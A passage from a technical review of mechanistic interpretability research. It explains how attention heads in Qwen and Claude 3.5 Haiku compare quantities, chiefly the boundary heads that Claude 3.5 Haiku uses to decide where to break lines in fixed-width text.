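This reduces finding the maximum to finding the most recent number whose flag is on, with the flag as the match term and recency as the tie-breaker. Hindupur and colleagues hypothesize a similar process, which checks backwards through the numbers until it reaches a flag that is on, but they leave the head's mechanism to future work. The first number is a special case because the model computes separately, at the third number's position, whether the first is the maximum.

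Some evidence favours the flags, since patching the flag at the second or third number shifts the model's output towards the predicted answer. But all the three-number evidence is weaker. Patches rarely changed the answer, so IIA gave too little signal, and Hindupur and colleagues used position recovery instead. It measures how far a patch moves the difference between two answers' output scores, as a fraction of the difference between the two unpatched runs. A patch can score well on it without changing the model's answer. Nobody has yet separated flags from sizes in this head's keys, which would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

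### Claude 3.5 Haiku compares counts in the score

The clearest case of a comparison inside an attention score comes from line breaking, a task that does not look numerical. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so to place a newline correctly it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. It does this reliably by the third line on text wrapped at any width from 15 to 150 characters.

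A linear probe can read the character count from the state after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the average states for counts 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than a straight line. Line widths lie on a similar curve at the newline tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads", which attend from the current token back to the previous newline. For one of these heads, they passed the count directions through $W_Q$ and the line-width directions through $W_K$. Before this step, the cosine similarity between a count and the equal width was at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-aligned pairs had a similarity close to 1, and each count aligned best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the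 line width.

Rotation explains how the offset arises. Put the count $i$ on a circle at the angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$. If $W_Q$ turns the query forward by $\omega\varepsilon$, the score becomes

$$s = A \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

and peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. A RoPE head uses the same phase shift to favour a token at a fixed distance. Here the angles come from the content of the states.

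One circle isn't enough in practice. Suppose $\varepsilon = 8$ and $A = 20$. If the circle turns once every 200 characters, the score only falls from 20 with 8 characters left to 19.4 with none left. If it turns once every 40 characters, the score with none left drops to 6.2, but the score with 48 left is 20 again, which is a false alarm. A curve that bends through more dimensions can have a narrow peak without returning to full height. Some rebound remains in the real heads, and Gurnee and colleagues report that softmax makes the model robust to it.

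A single coordinate would fail altogether, as they point out, because the product of count and width has no peak where the two meet.

### Several heads for one distance

The output of a single boundary head can be ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues describe one whose output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so one varies mainly between 10 and 20 characters remaining and another between 5 and 15. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

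In these heads, the comparison determines how much attention the newline receives, and other tokens receive the rest, much as the separator does in the hand-built construction. In the next-larger rule, the comparison instead determines which number receives the attention. The score in these heads peaks when the two counts differ by a fixed amount, so it is closer to nearest-value lookup than to a test of which count is greater.

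Gurnee and colleagues ran causal tests on the quantities before and after the boundary heads. In one prompt, the line width is 50 and the current line has reached 42 characters, so "aluminum.", which takes ten characters, does not fit. Replacing the count within its six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line, and so did replacing the estimate of characters remaining within its two-dimensional subspace. Removing either subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token should be a newline.

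None of these tests changes the attention score directly. The evidence about the score is the alignment computed from the weights and the measured attention on the newline, which peaks at different distances from the line's end in different heads. Together with the interventions on either side of the score, this makes a strong case, but the model is closed, so outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements.

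### What separates the tasks

The two studies with contrasting titles disagree less than the titles suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku also compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it plans to write next. Near the end of the network, these two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces of the same state. When they are added, a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, that boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This arrangement is very nearly the same as Qwen's, though Claude 3.5 Haiku also makes comparisons inside attention scores.

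Location alone does not explain the difference. For the next word, both quantities are already at the current position, so no head has to fetch anything, whereas the line width is at an earlier newline. But Qwen's first number is also at an earlier token, and head 14 fetches its size without comparing it.

The range of differences that matter is a more likely reason. A model predicting line breaks needs fine distinctions only over the last 20 or so characters, and a few scores that each peak at a set distance cover that range well. To find the maximum of two numbers, it has to give the right answer for every difference from −89 to 89, and a narrow peak covers few of them. The sine score above would cover them all, but its margin shrinks for close numbers, and $A$ would have to be about ten times larger to separate 46 from 47. MLP neurons can divide the plane into regions and handle each separately.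 Nobody has tested this explanation, and models may also get more practice at line breaks, since wrapped text is common in training data.

The tasks also differ in what they could reveal about how heads choose between numbers. In a document wrapped at a constant width, the newline keys have nearly the same value, so a boundary head doesn't need to rank them. Qwen's two-number prompt gives head 14 only one earlier number in the question. Only the three-number prompts contain several candidates for one query, as in the sorting and Max-of-K models, and the only result there is the observation that head 27 attends to the right one.
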